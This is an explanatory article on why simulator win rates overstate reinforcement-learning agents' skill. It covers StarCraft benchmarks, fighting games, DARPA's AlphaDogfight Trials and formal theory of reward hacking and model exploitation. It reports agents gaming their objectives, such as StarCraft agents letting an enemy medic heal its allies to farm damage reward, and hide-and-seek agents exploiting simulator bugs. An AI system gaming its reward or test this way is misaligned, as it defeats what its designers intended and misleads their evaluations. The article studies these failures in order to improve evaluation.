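# Simulator exploits and adaptive opponents: what a reinforcement-learning agent's win rate shows

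## What a win rate in a simulator measures

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. It has produced strong players of board games and video games, as well as controllers for robots. Much of the training happens in simulators because simulated games are cheap and fast, and nothing breaks when the program loses. Developers often summarize the results as a win rate. If a program wins 95 of 100 simulated games, that figure alone doesn't show whether it has learned the game the simulator represents or found something that works only in that simulator, through those controls or against those opponents.

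The agent is the program that learns. At each step it receives a description of the current state (positions, speeds, remaining health) and picks an action. The simulator, a program whose rules approximate those of the real contest, computes what happens next. A reward function then returns a number, which might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and a small fraction for damage dealt during the game. An episode is one complete game. The agent's policy, usually a neural network, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts that network over many episodes to increase the total reward. The real contest affects training only to the extent that the simulator and the reward reproduce it.

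The agent also needs an opponent, often a hand-written script. In self-play, the opponent is a current or past copy of the agent, so it improves as the agent does. The choice of training opponent matters, and not always in the obvious way. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), a study of a card game, compared training against the current copy, saved earlier copies and one fixed script. Training against the current copy worked best, even for beating that script, though the training budget was small and older copies might help in a longer run. After training, testers normally switch off all learning, so the win rate describes an agent that no longer adapts, while a human opponent keeps learning during the match.

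### What the designer fixes

Written out, the win rate of a policy π is

W(π) = Σₒ D(o) · P(π beats o | M, I)

where M is the simulator with its rules, I is the interface (what the agent may see, what it may do and how fast), and D(o) is the share of test games against opponent o. Training sets only π. The designer sets M, I and D, and a change in any of them can give the same policy a different number.

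Win rates also have sampling error, but it is the smaller worry. Winning 95 of 100 games is consistent with a true win rate of roughly 89% to 98%. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a badminton simulator with learned players, gives an error of about 7 percentage points either way for 200 rallies when each side wins about half. A longer test under the same settings reduces this error, but it can't show how the agent would perform under different settings.

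The opponents are the easiest of the three to get wrong. For example, the popular StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) consists of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which each agent controls one unit. Its creators described the enemy as the game's built-in AI at the "very difficult" level. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, doubted this and tried the difficulty settings in turn on three maps, with the random seed fixed and their own units acting at random. The rewards were identical to at least the tenth decimal place. Removing the AI player from the game changed nothing either. The enemy units had been following one order, written into each map file, to move to a given point and attack whatever they met.

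Deng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SMAC-Hard*, tested whether policies trained to beat that enemy could also beat others. They report that nearly all algorithms reach win rates close to 100% on the original maps within 10 million steps of training. They trained four algorithms on those maps for that long, then tested the frozen policies against new scripts. All four scored zero on 12 of the 23 maps. The new test bed also changed how the program runs the two sides, so the new opponents may not account for the whole drop. A cleaner comparison used a single map, where the team trained two algorithms separately against an enemy that shot the nearest unit and one that shot the weakest. Both algorithms reached perfect or near-perfect scores against each enemy. When the enemy picked one of the two habits at random, and the algorithms trained just as long against that mixture, their win rates were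 37% and 39%.

Even a win rate against several opponents can overstate an agent's skill. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) reports perfect scores against four scripted "rush" bots, but it also plays all the opponents against one another and finds that those four belong to the weak half of the pool. *The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (2023), written by the organisers of a multi-agent competition, accepts ten straight wins over the built-in AI as a reasonable first screen but calls the same statistic a poor indicator of performance against unknown opponents. An average can also hide which opponents an agent beats. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) points out that a single skill rating has no predictive power in a game that works like rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

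The simulator's rules also affect the win rate, though less visibly. SMAC starts every episode of a given map with the same units in the same places. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies whose only inputs were the time step and the agent's ID number. These policies did significantly worse overall than policies with normal observations, and on four maps they learned nothing useful. On four other maps, however, one algorithm won as often with these limited inputs as with normal observations. A near-perfect win rate on those maps is therefore no evidence that an agent responds to what the enemy does, since a memorised sequence of moves would win as often.

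Michalski and colleagues trained agents in a lightweight imitation of SMAC that they had written, then tested them in the original without further training. The average score fell from 20 to 9 in one battle and from 20.3 to 4.5 in another, and it held in only one of six. These scores are reward totals, not win rates, and part of the gap arises because the two programs count damage differently. The trained agents still outscored their untrained versions in all six battles, which Michalski and colleagues take as a sign that some skill carried over. Smaller changes to a simulator can matter too. In the notes to *SMAC*, WhiRL, the research group behind the benchmark, warns that results are not always comparable between versions of StarCraft II.

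*Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes a fighting-game agent whose interface let it read positions and velocities directly from the game's memory and act 30 times a second. It outscored the ranked professionals in the published results. *At Human Speed* (2018), a follow-up on the same game, treats human reaction time as a handicap that the earlier agent did not have. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) imposes this handicap, delaying its agent's decisions by 230 milliseconds on average to match professional players of the game it studies. Three versions with different fighting styles won 11 of 12, 5 of 12 and 5 of 10 games against professionals. The samples are small, but a speed advantage explains these results less easily than it explains the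 2017 agent's.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) distinguish fairness of input (what each side can see) from fairness of output (what each side can do, and how fast and precisely). Their examples include OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2, which received the health of every visible unit as data, whereas a person has to click on the units one by one. DeepMind's StarCraft agent AlphaStar beat two professionals in private matches while seeing every unhidden part of the map at once. Its developers then made it move a camera as a person does, and it lost a live match to one of the two. One match with an altered agent is not enough to show how much the wider view had helped.

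### Four sources of a win

A win can therefore come from several places. Imagine an agent that learns table tennis in a simulator.

- Transferable skill: it serves short to the backhand because players there return weakly, which would work on a real table.
- Simulator exploit: it aims at the top of the net, where a bug lets the ball pass through.
- Interface advantage: it reads the exact spin of the ball from the program's memory, where a camera would record a blur.
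- Opponent overfitting: it plays to the right late in every rally because the training opponent always steps left.

A win can combine general skill with exploitation of a particular opponent's weaknesses, and a win rate does not separate the two. Firoiu and colleagues trained two kinds of learner against the built-in AI of Super Smash Bros. Melee at its highest difficulty. Both beat it and reached similar average rewards within a day. One kind attacked and counter-attacked much as people do. The other consistently moved to the edge of the stage and let the AI land the first blow of a two-blow attack, so that the second blow missed and carried the AI off the stage to its death. Someone who saw only the learning curves would have judged the two equally good. The researchers thought neither would challenge even a low-level competitive player, because the built-in AI does not play as experienced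 people do.

An agent trained through self-play instead of against a scripted opponent can still have weaknesses that opponents can exploit. The agent that did well against professionals had trained against old copies of itself, but one player found that crouching at the edge of the stage made it stop attacking and eventually fall off the other side. Firoiu and colleagues suspect that no copy had ever crouched there during training.

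### Strange tactics and the survival test

Exploits can't be reliably identified by eye, because a tactic that people rarely use or consider foolish may still be sound play. In the early 1990s TD-Gammon, a backgammon program trained by self-play, split its back checkers on certain opening rolls when experts favoured a riskier move. Computer analysis later confirmed the program's choice, which is now the standard play for three opening rolls, as Canaan and colleagues recount. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that it estimated a human would choose with a probability close to one in ten million, and it won the match 4–1. A simulator can also reproduce the rules of backgammon and Go exactly, which leaves little room for simulator exploits in those games.

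A better test is to freeze the policy, change only the suspected feature and play again. If the agent stops winning, its earlier wins depended on that feature. For the table-tennis agent, this means fixing the net, making the spin reading less precise or bringing in an opponent who steps both ways.

On some SMAC maps, a few ranged units face a group of stronger hand-to-hand fighters, and the sound tactic is kiting, which means repeatedly retreating and shooting so that the pursuers never reach them. When Deng and colleagues replaced the opponents' scripts, three of their four algorithms did better on the harder version of this battle (53% to 86%) than on the easy one (34% to 41%). Their explanation is that agents could win the easy map by plain aggression, which the new opponents punished, while the hard map had required kiting, which still worked. This does not explain the fourth algorithm,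 which went from 37% to zero. On a different map, many agents had learned to hide until enemy units reached their marching point and stood idle, then kill them one at a time. Every algorithm scored zero on that map against the new scripts.

The test has limits. Michalski and colleagues believe that kiting is much harder in their imitation of StarCraft, because attacks there land instantly and leave no time to step away. A lower win rate in that program would not make kiting an exploit, since the real StarCraft does have the delay. The change has to bring the simulator closer to the real contest, or at least stay within what the real contest might contain. A frozen agent may also fail merely because it never met the changed condition in training. Retraining it under that condition shows whether the tactic comes back. A tactic that survives the test may still depend on a flaw that the tester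 didn't think to change. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of such cases, describes agents trained at hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. After the researchers patched a trick of running away for ever, the agents found other bugs.

### Wrong reward, wrong simulator

An agent can succeed in a simulator without learning the intended task if the designer makes either of two mistakes. The reward may specify a different goal from the one the designer intended, or the goal may be right but the simulator may get the consequences of actions wrong.

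Michalski and colleagues found a clear example of a wrong reward. Their program rewarded agents for damage dealt, with bonuses for kills and for winning, on a scale meant to top out at 20. In one battle, the enemy had a medical unit that healed its comrades. The agents learned to kill it last, and even to hold their fire while it healed the others, so that they could do the same damage twice. They averaged 24.6. The simulator computed everything correctly, but the reward gave agents points for prolonging a battle that the designers wanted them to win.

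*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) gives an example of a wrong simulator, a neural network trained on 10,000 recorded rows of a four-legged robot's movement, none of which included a fall. Policies trained inside these networks fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 episodes under actual physics equations. Staying upright was the right objective, but the simulator had no data from which to learn what falling looks like, although it predicted held-out recordings accurately. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the general effect "simulation optimisation bias" and warn that the resulting behaviour can damage a robot. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), on a robotic fish, goes as far as to suggest that anything a simulator cannot penalise is free reward to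 the policy, though the study did not include a run of an unconstrained policy on the fish and does not claim to have proved this.

A wrong reward and a wrong simulator both look like success during training, because the rising curve plots the stated reward as the simulator computes it, not the intended goal or the real consequences. Interconnects' essay *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* makes the general point that a reinforcement-learning optimiser has access only to the environment it is in. In the real contest, a policy trained on a wrong reward can go on competently doing what nobody wanted, while a policy trained in a wrong simulator tends to stop working. Testing whether the behaviour survives the move to the real contest can therefore expose a wrong simulator but may miss a wrong reward. To catch a wrong reward, a tester has to measure the intended result separately.

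The evidence begins with theory and a single contest, the 2020 AlphaDogfight Trials, in which a learned agent beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulation. The theory formally defines reward hacking, model exploitation, and exploitability, which measures how badly a winning agent can lose. Experiments that train an opponent against a frozen agent come next, followed by records of exploits, matches against people who adapt, and trials on physical machines.

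## The AlphaDogfight Trials: a 5–0 win and the doubts about it

In August 2020 a learned agent beat an experienced fighter pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. These fights concluded the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military, set up to test whether a program could learn close-range air combat. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events. Eight teams entered, from large defence contractors to a four-person firm. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the teams spent less than a year developing their agents.

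Colonel Dan Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager and a former F-16 pilot, recalled in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that many agents in the first trial hit the ground or flew off in some direction instead of fighting the enemy. By the three-day final the agents could fight, and on the first day they met opponents that APL had written or trained. On the second day they met one another. The best four then played a knockout, with 20 fights to a match. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), APL's later account, gives the kills: Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2, Heron Systems beat Aurora 17–2, and Heron beat Lockheed 16–4 in the final.

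Heron's agent, Falco, then faced a pilot whom DARPA identified only by his call sign, "Banger". He had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had recently graduated from the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*. Falco won all five fights, and Banger never hit it.

Lockheed's second-placed agent, PHANG-MAN, also beat a graduate of that course 5–0, according to its developers, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. They don't name the pilot, so the two agents may have beaten the same person. Two teams with different designs got the same score, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one neural network explains the result. A flaw in the simulator could still explain it, because both agents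 had trained there.

### What counted as a hit

The simulator used JSBSim, an open-source flight model, to compute how an F-16 responds to its controls. An agent could set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times per simulated second. It received, without sensor noise, its own aircraft's state and the opponent's position, velocity, orientation and remaining health. A fight lasted at most 300 seconds. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero, either from gun damage or from dropping below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck.

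The guns fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent lay within one degree of the line through its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. Pope and colleagues give the damage per second at a distance of d feet as

D(d) = (3000 − d) / 2500

and as zero outside that range. They don't state the starting health, but if it is 1, which would fit the scale of the formula, the numbers work out as follows.

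| Distance | Damage per second | Time on target needed to destroy | Radius of the one-degree cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ft | 1.0 | 1 second | 9 ft |
| 1,750 ft | 0.5 | 2 seconds | 31 ft |
| 3,000 ft | 0 | no damage | 52 ft |

Head-on attacks are very effective under this formula. Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other with a closing speed of v feet per second, and one keeps its nose pointed at the other throughout. The damage it does between 3,000 feet and 500 feet totals 1250/v. If each aircraft flies at about 425 miles per hour, v is roughly 1,250 and the total is about 1, so a single well-aimed pass is enough to destroy the opponent. If both pilots aim well, both aircraft come out nearly destroyed, and a small difference in aim decides the fight.

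The final between the two best agents looked much like this. In most of the fights, Lockheed's PHANG-MAN did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, while Heron's Falco survived with little health left. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, said in Aviation Week's article *DARPA* that both aircraft would be doing damage, but Lockheed's nose would drift off target for fractions of a second while Heron's stayed on.

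The same attack is much harder with a real gun. A Navy F/A-18 squadron commander writes in The War Zone that a pilot has to work out the target's plane of motion, its range and the lead, which is how far ahead to aim so that the bullets and the target arrive together. In a normal head-on pass, the pilot has around three seconds to do this while avoiding a collision, and the commander considers it a low-probability shot. The simulated weapon needed no lead, and Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, compares it to a laser beam. It also had no trigger, which Bell admitted was convenient because an agent gets very little data from which to learn when to fire.

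The scoring rule therefore probably overstated the value of a head-on attack for both the pilot and the agents, but only the agents had spent months learning what the rule rewarded.

### How the reward produced the tactics

Damage alone is a poor training signal because an agent that flies at random almost never points its nose at the enemy from the right distance to do any. Lockheed's engineers therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, a practice called reward shaping. They trained three policies separately, each with its own reward, and then a fourth that selected ten times a second which of the three controlled the aircraft. The published reward formulas let readers trace the agent's tactics to particular terms.

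The two most important angles are the track angle θ, measured from the agent's nose to the opponent, and the adverse angle φ, measured from the opponent's tail to the agent. The track angle is zero when the agent points straight at the opponent. The adverse angle is zero when the agent is directly behind the opponent and 180 degrees when it is directly in front. Dividing both angles by 180 scales them to between 0 and 1.

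The "control zone" policy took its name from the area behind an aircraft's tail where the aircraft in front can do nothing to undo the pursuer's advantage. Fighter pilots helped to design its reward, which included this term for position:

(θ − 2) · S(φ) − θ + 1

S is a smooth switch, close to 0 when the agent is behind the opponent and close to 1 when it is in front. An agent pointing straight at its opponent has θ = 0. It earns about +1 from directly behind, where S ≈ 0, and about −1 when the two are nose to nose, where S ≈ 1, so the policy learned to get behind its opponent.

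In the two "shooter" policies, the engineers replaced that term with −θ^(4/9), which depends only on where the agent's own nose points. It reaches its maximum, zero, when the agent points straight at the opponent, whether from behind or head-on. The shooters lost reward when the opponent's nose pointed within about two degrees of them, but were not otherwise penalized for being in front of the opponent. They learned to attack from every side, including head-on, which Pope and colleagues attribute to the angle left out of the new term. The weight on a hit doubled between 2,900 and 1,000 feet for the "aggressive" shooter and stayed the same for the "conservative" one.

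PHANG-MAN flew straight at a human pilot, probably because the rewards for two of its three policies did not favor getting behind the opponent. The head-on attack scored well under the contest's rules, but PHANG-MAN's use of it is weak evidence about real dogfights. Falco's case is less clear because Bell did not describe its reward. He did say that Heron trained it against a league of 102 agents with different rewards, control methods and network designs, which should have made it harder for Falco to rely on any one opponent's habits.

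The reward may also help explain why Lockheed lost the final. PHANG-MAN landed 7% more shots than Heron's agent, but from farther away, so each did less damage on average. Inside 800 feet it seemed to break off its attack to set up the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. Pope and colleagues suspect two causes. In some of the training, they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten so that the agent would see longer exchanges of fire, which may have taught it to be patient. They had also left the opponent's health out of the agent's inputs, so it couldn't tell when one more hit would win.

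Their formulas suggest a third cause, which they don't mention. As the range closes, the reward for a shot falls to half its weight at 1,000 feet and to about 2% at 800 feet. But at 800 feet the simulator still awarded 0.88 damage per second, close to its maximum. If the printed formula is the one the engineers used in training, the agent had almost no incentive to take some of the most valuable shots in the contest.

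Pope and colleagues add that when PHANG-MAN survived the first exchange, it could generally gain a better position and keep it. They had reason to see it this way because they had lost the final, and they give no count. But if they are right, the 16–4 score mostly measured accuracy in the opening seconds, and a contest in which gun hits were harder to score might have ranked the two agents differently.

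### Rounding errors that changed the winner

Lockheed's team also found that the same agent could win a fight on one computer and lose it on another. When they ran identical networks on the same inputs, in identical software containers but on graphics processors of different designs, the outputs differed by about one part in a million. An agent sends 50 commands a second, and each command affects the state from which it computes the next, so these differences built up until the simulated F-16 flew a different path on each processor. Sometimes the paths differed enough to change the result of the fight. The team suspected that the processors round numbers differently but had not confirmed it.

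To fix this, they trained all the policies with state values truncated to six decimal places and control commands truncated to two. If one processor computes a stick position of 0.431234 and another computes 0.431235, both now send 0.43, so the aircraft follow the same path.

The changes went in both directions, so they needn't have inflated PHANG-MAN's win rate, and Pope and colleagues don't report how often they happened. Dogfights may simply be sensitive to small disturbances. Still, a handful of fights from fixed starting positions is an unreliable basis for a comparison, because a change of hardware could alter the score. The tested conditions were also narrow. Errors of a millionth were enough to disturb the results, while an aircraft that estimates its opponent's position from radar or cameras would face errors many times larger. Truncation makes results match between two computers,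 but it doesn't train an agent to handle bad data. Pope and colleagues list imperfect information and randomised simulator settings as future work.

### Artefacts in the simulator, habits in the pilot

Javorsek, who ran the programme, was among those who doubted the result. In The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020), he said the agents could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" and that he had seen "some peculiar behaviors" in the fights. He added that modelling and simulation is "doomed to succeed". He did not name a particular artefact, so his remark is only a reason to look for one.

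The most specific complaint concerns two training rules that the simulator did not enforce. American pilots practising dogfighting may not pass within 500 feet of each other or take gunshots at angles above 135 degrees, where 180 is head-on. Javorsek told Aviation Week that both aircraft routinely broke these rules. Falco's standard opening was to turn straight towards its opponent and attack nose-on, veering away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that it sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision.

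One reply is that these are safety rules for practice, and an enemy has no reason to follow them. On this view, the artefact came from Banger's years of training, which had taught him to avoid positions that the rules forbid. The agent had no such habits. Banger himself told Aviation Week that he might not be comfortable flying where he could hit something or taking a shot at such an angle, "and the AI would exploit that". He also said that in combat he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot for him. The Navy commander agrees that most pilots aren't in the habit of taking head-on shots, since they can't train for them.

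This is a good reply to the complaint about rules, but it doesn't settle whether the tactic would work. The 500-foot limit also has a practical reason. The Center for Public Integrity points out that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine. Pope and colleagues list gun damage and the hard deck as the ways to lose all health, and they mention neither collisions nor debris. If the simulator left those out, Falco could attack at close range without facing dangers that a real pilot would face.

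The same problem makes it harder to judge Banger's tactics. Hunt observes in *Welcome to the future of air combat* that Banger mostly tried to manage the fight and avoid unlikely shots that would lose him energy, while the agent took every chance it got. Declining an unlikely shot can be sound judgement with a real gun, but it is a mistake in a simulator where pointing the nose at the opponent always does damage. Banger may therefore have lost partly because he fought as he would in a real aircraft, though we can't tell from the score how much of his caution was mere habit.

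#### What each side could see and do

Critics also objected that the agent had perfect information. It received its opponent's exact position at every moment, even when the opponent was directly behind it, and DeMay and colleagues concede that this was unrealistic. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and used replica controls. APL designed his display with current and former pilots and intended it to match what the agent received. It showed him the distance to the opponent, the closing speed and the relative altitude, and according to Pope and colleagues an icon pointed towards the enemy whenever it was out of view. This gave him help he would not have had in a real cockpit, but he still had to find the numbers, read them and turn them into stick movements, whereas the agent received them all at once. In Canaan and colleagues' terms, the organisers had improved fairness of input without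 making the two sides equal.

Speed of control is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. The simulator accepted a command only every 20 milliseconds, or 50 a second, although Air & Space Forces Magazine credits the agent with adjustments on a "nanosecond level". Bell estimated that Falco issued about ten commands a second and thought that many competitors were using all 50. He credited the slower rate with smoother flying, because the agent had to plan its path about three seconds ahead to keep a target in the cone. Falco therefore beat the other programs without having the fastest controls. It still had a speed advantage over a person, since the tenth of a second between its commands is well under the 230-millisecond delay that the developers of the fighting-game agent used to match professional players.

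Some of the simplifications favoured the human. Both aircraft spent much of the last fight turning at nine times the force of gravity, but Banger was sitting in a chair and felt none of that load. The Navy commander once held it for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge, then went home to take a nap. Falco stayed within the limits of the F-16, so it won no fight by making a turn that the real aircraft couldn't. It is less clear which side benefited from the absence of missiles, radars, wingmen and jamming, though Hunt argues that this took away many of the tricks an experienced pilot would normally use.

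Even after allowing for all this, experts disagreed about what the win showed. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, called the contest "totally AI theater" in FedScoop's *AI beat a fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight*. She suspected that DARPA had picked dogfighting because it is cool and fairly easy to program. DARPA's Tim Grayson more or less agreed about the programming, describing dogfighting to Aviation Week as a closed-world problem that an algorithm can learn well. Javorsek became more confident over time. In 2020 he told Pressman that pilots never trust simulation alone, but his slides for a conference talk in March 2021, *Air Combat Simulation and Training*, state that the competition "proves AI outperforms human in aspects of air combat". Five simulated fights can support that only if "aspects" means something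 as narrow as aiming under these rules. The slides also call for increasingly realistic experiments, a conclusion the fights support better.

### The fifth fight

APL did not let the agents learn during the event, so only Banger could adapt between fights. Banger had practised with the headset and watched Falco's earlier matches. In the first fight he mostly followed standard practice, then began to change his approach. He survived longer in each round, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, though he got no closer to hitting Falco.

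After losing four fights, he told the audience that "the standard things that we do as fighter pilots are not working". He had realised that he was losing most of his health in the first turn. For the fifth fight, he planned to stay out of the path of Falco's nose, either by getting inside its turn or by keeping well outside. DeMay and colleagues describe him manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight to prolong it, and for the first time he got through the early passes. He then descended, to the hard deck according to Aviation Week and to 13,000 feet according to The Next Web.

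Flying low was a sensible tactic. Bell said that in earlier trials Heron's agents had crashed through the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations, and he thought Banger was trying to exploit that weakness. Heron had spent the run-up to the final reducing those crashes to zero. For a few seconds Falco couldn't get its nose low enough to shoot, but then it came round behind Banger and won.

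Of the five fights, this one is the strongest evidence of Falco's skill. Banger had identified the suspected trick, a quick kill in the opening pass, and prevented it. An agent that had learned only that trick should have struggled, as the Super Smash Bros. agent did when a player crouched at the edge of the stage. Falco instead won a long turning fight and finished it from behind, as pilots are taught to do. The whole result is therefore hard to dismiss as a head-on exploit. The fight also shows that Heron's developers had fixed at least one weakness before an opponent could use it.

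This is still evidence from only one fight, and Falco kept its other advantages: noiseless data, the gun that needed no lead and an opponent with no missiles. Exact control of speed and angle matters in long turning fights, and the Navy commander counts it among the agent's main strengths, so noiseless data may have helped as much here as in the first four fights. It is also unknown whether the pilot would have found a weakness in Falco with one more attempt or many more.

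### What five fights leave open

Five fights are a small sample. Even if they had been independent, a 5–0 score would be consistent with a true win rate as low as 48%, using the usual 95% confidence interval. They weren't independent, because Banger changed his tactics as he went. The whole match lasted about 10 minutes according to Aviation Week, and under two minutes according to Pressman. Falco had a much longer record against other programs, with 213 kills and 16 losses, but those programs had trained on the same simulator and did not study Falco between rounds of the final as a person would.

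Testers would have to freeze Falco and change one feature of the simulation at a time to separate its skill from simulator artefacts. They could add realistic error to the opponent's position, delay the agent's commands, require the agent to aim ahead of its target, or count a near-collision as a loss. Neither DeMay and colleagues nor Pope and colleagues report such tests. Without them, the argument over whether aim, information or tactics won the match rests on viewers' impressions.

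Brett Darcey, who ran Heron, told the journalist Sue Halpern that the company had since used Falco to fly drones 74 times without a crash, in an article that Low (2022) reposted as *Air Force AI Fighter Pilots Are Strapped In*. This is evidence that Falco could control an aircraft outside the simulator where it had learned. Darcey gave no results for fights against an opponent, so it doesn't show whether Falco's tactics would have worked there too. In Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*, DARPA's Ryan Hefron acknowledged that later flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16, under other AI software showed some differences from the simulated results.

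## Theory: how a flawed simulator can reverse the ranking of policies

No published test has settled whether the AlphaDogfight agents won by exploiting an artefact of their simulator, and mathematics can't settle it either. But mathematics can establish when two policies must rank differently in a simulator and in the real contest, and it can put an upper bound on how much real performance is lost by choosing the policy that ranks higher in the simulator.

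### The value of a policy

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement-learning problem as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for choosing the starting state, a reward function R and a transition model T. The transition model gives the probability T(s′|s, a) that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s, so it is the simulator written out as a table of probabilities. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. The value of a policy π is the total discounted reward it can expect:

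J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly how many steps ahead still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. If the only reward is 1 for a win and γ is very close to 1, J is almost the same as the win rate.

A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action in that state and adding up the results also gives J.

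### Two ways to reverse a ranking

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions R and R′ are hackable if, in the same environment, there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_R(π) > J_R(π′) and J_R′(π) < J_R′(π′)

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1 point. A stated reward that gives points for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen never reverses the owner's preferences. A reward that gives points only for the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A flat reward of 1 point per room can also reverse the owner's preferences if the rooms differ enough in value. It doesn't if the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen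 at 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the flat reward ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone (2 points against 1), while the owner would prefer the kitchen alone (3 against 2.5).

The StarCraft agents that held their fire while an enemy medic healed its allies had found a reversal of this kind, in which the damage reward ranked their policy above a quick win.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation in the same way, but keeps the reward fixed and compares two transition models. The models T and T′ are exploitable if there are two policies for which

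J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π) < J_T′(π′)

A world model is a program that predicts what will follow from an action. It is often a neural network trained on recorded data, but a hand-written simulator also fits the definition. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze model that mistakenly lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in 3 steps instead of 7. Taking the shortcut is the better policy in the model, but in the real maze the wall blocks the agent.

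### Why some reversal is almost inevitable

The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is that any two models are exploitable if neither is trivial, they are not equivalent, and the set of policies contains an open set. A model is trivial if all policies have the same value under it, and two models are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. The set of policies contains an open set if, for at least one policy, every sufficiently small change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition.

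The proof compares the gradient of J in the simulator with its gradient in the real contest. J is the solution to a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities and therefore smooth. Its gradient at each policy is the direction of adjustment that raises J fastest.

If the two gradients point in different directions, some small adjustment raises the value in the simulator and lowers it in reality. Suppose an agent can adjust the probability that it attacks head-on in one situation and the probability that it turns in behind its opponent in another. In the simulator, raising the first probability adds value at a rate of 3 and raising the second at a rate of 1, while in a real fight the rates are 1 and 3. Either change alone is an improvement in both. But if the agent raises the first probability slightly and lowers the second by the same amount, its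 value rises at a rate of 2 in the simulator and falls at a rate of 2 in reality. The policies before and after this adjustment are an exploitable pair. A simulator can therefore get the direction of every effect right and still reverse a ranking because it gets the effects' relative sizes wrong.

If the gradients point in opposite directions, any step that helps in the simulator hurts in reality. The only other possibility is that they point the same way throughout the open set. Because J is a ratio of polynomials, they would then point the same way across the whole space of policies. Both models would therefore rank all policies the same way, so the models would be equivalent, which contradicts the theorem's assumption.

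Skalse and colleagues had already proved the corresponding result for rewards, but their argument relied on J being linear in the reward. J isn't linear in the transition probabilities, because an error at one step changes the states that all later steps start from. The gradient proof covers both rewards and transition probabilities.

The theorem still holds if we consider only policies within some fixed margin of the best, or only policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. The reversals are therefore not limited to hopeless policies that no training method would produce.

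#### What the theorem leaves open

The result is less alarming than it sounds because almost any imperfect simulator counts as exploitable, whether it has a tiny error in gravity or a gun that works like a laser. The label therefore can't separate good simulators from bad ones. The policies whose ranking is reversed may also differ by a negligible amount. Most importantly, the theorem proves that a misranked pair of policies exists, but not that training will choose the worse one.

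Skalse and colleagues say much the same about rewards, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They concede that their definition may be too strict, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls it particularly strict. One reason is that the definition treats both directions of error alike. It counts cases where the stated reward wrongly ranks a complicated policy low, even though training on that reward would be unlikely to find that policy. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards and saw reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings.

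### Wrong simulators, wrong rewards and short lists of policies

Every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking. Suppose π is better in reality and π′ is better in the simulator. We can keep the real transition model and define a new reward for each action in each state, equal to how much more often π′ takes that action there than π does. π′ scores higher than π under this new reward, by the sum of the squared differences in visit counts, while π still scores higher under the original reward. In the maze, the new reward would give an agent points for pushing against the wall.

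The distinction between a wrong reward and a wrong simulator is still useful. Writing the new reward requires already knowing both policies and how they behave in reality, so the construction can't be used to find exploits. The two errors also need different repairs, since the maze model needs solid walls and its original reward was fine.

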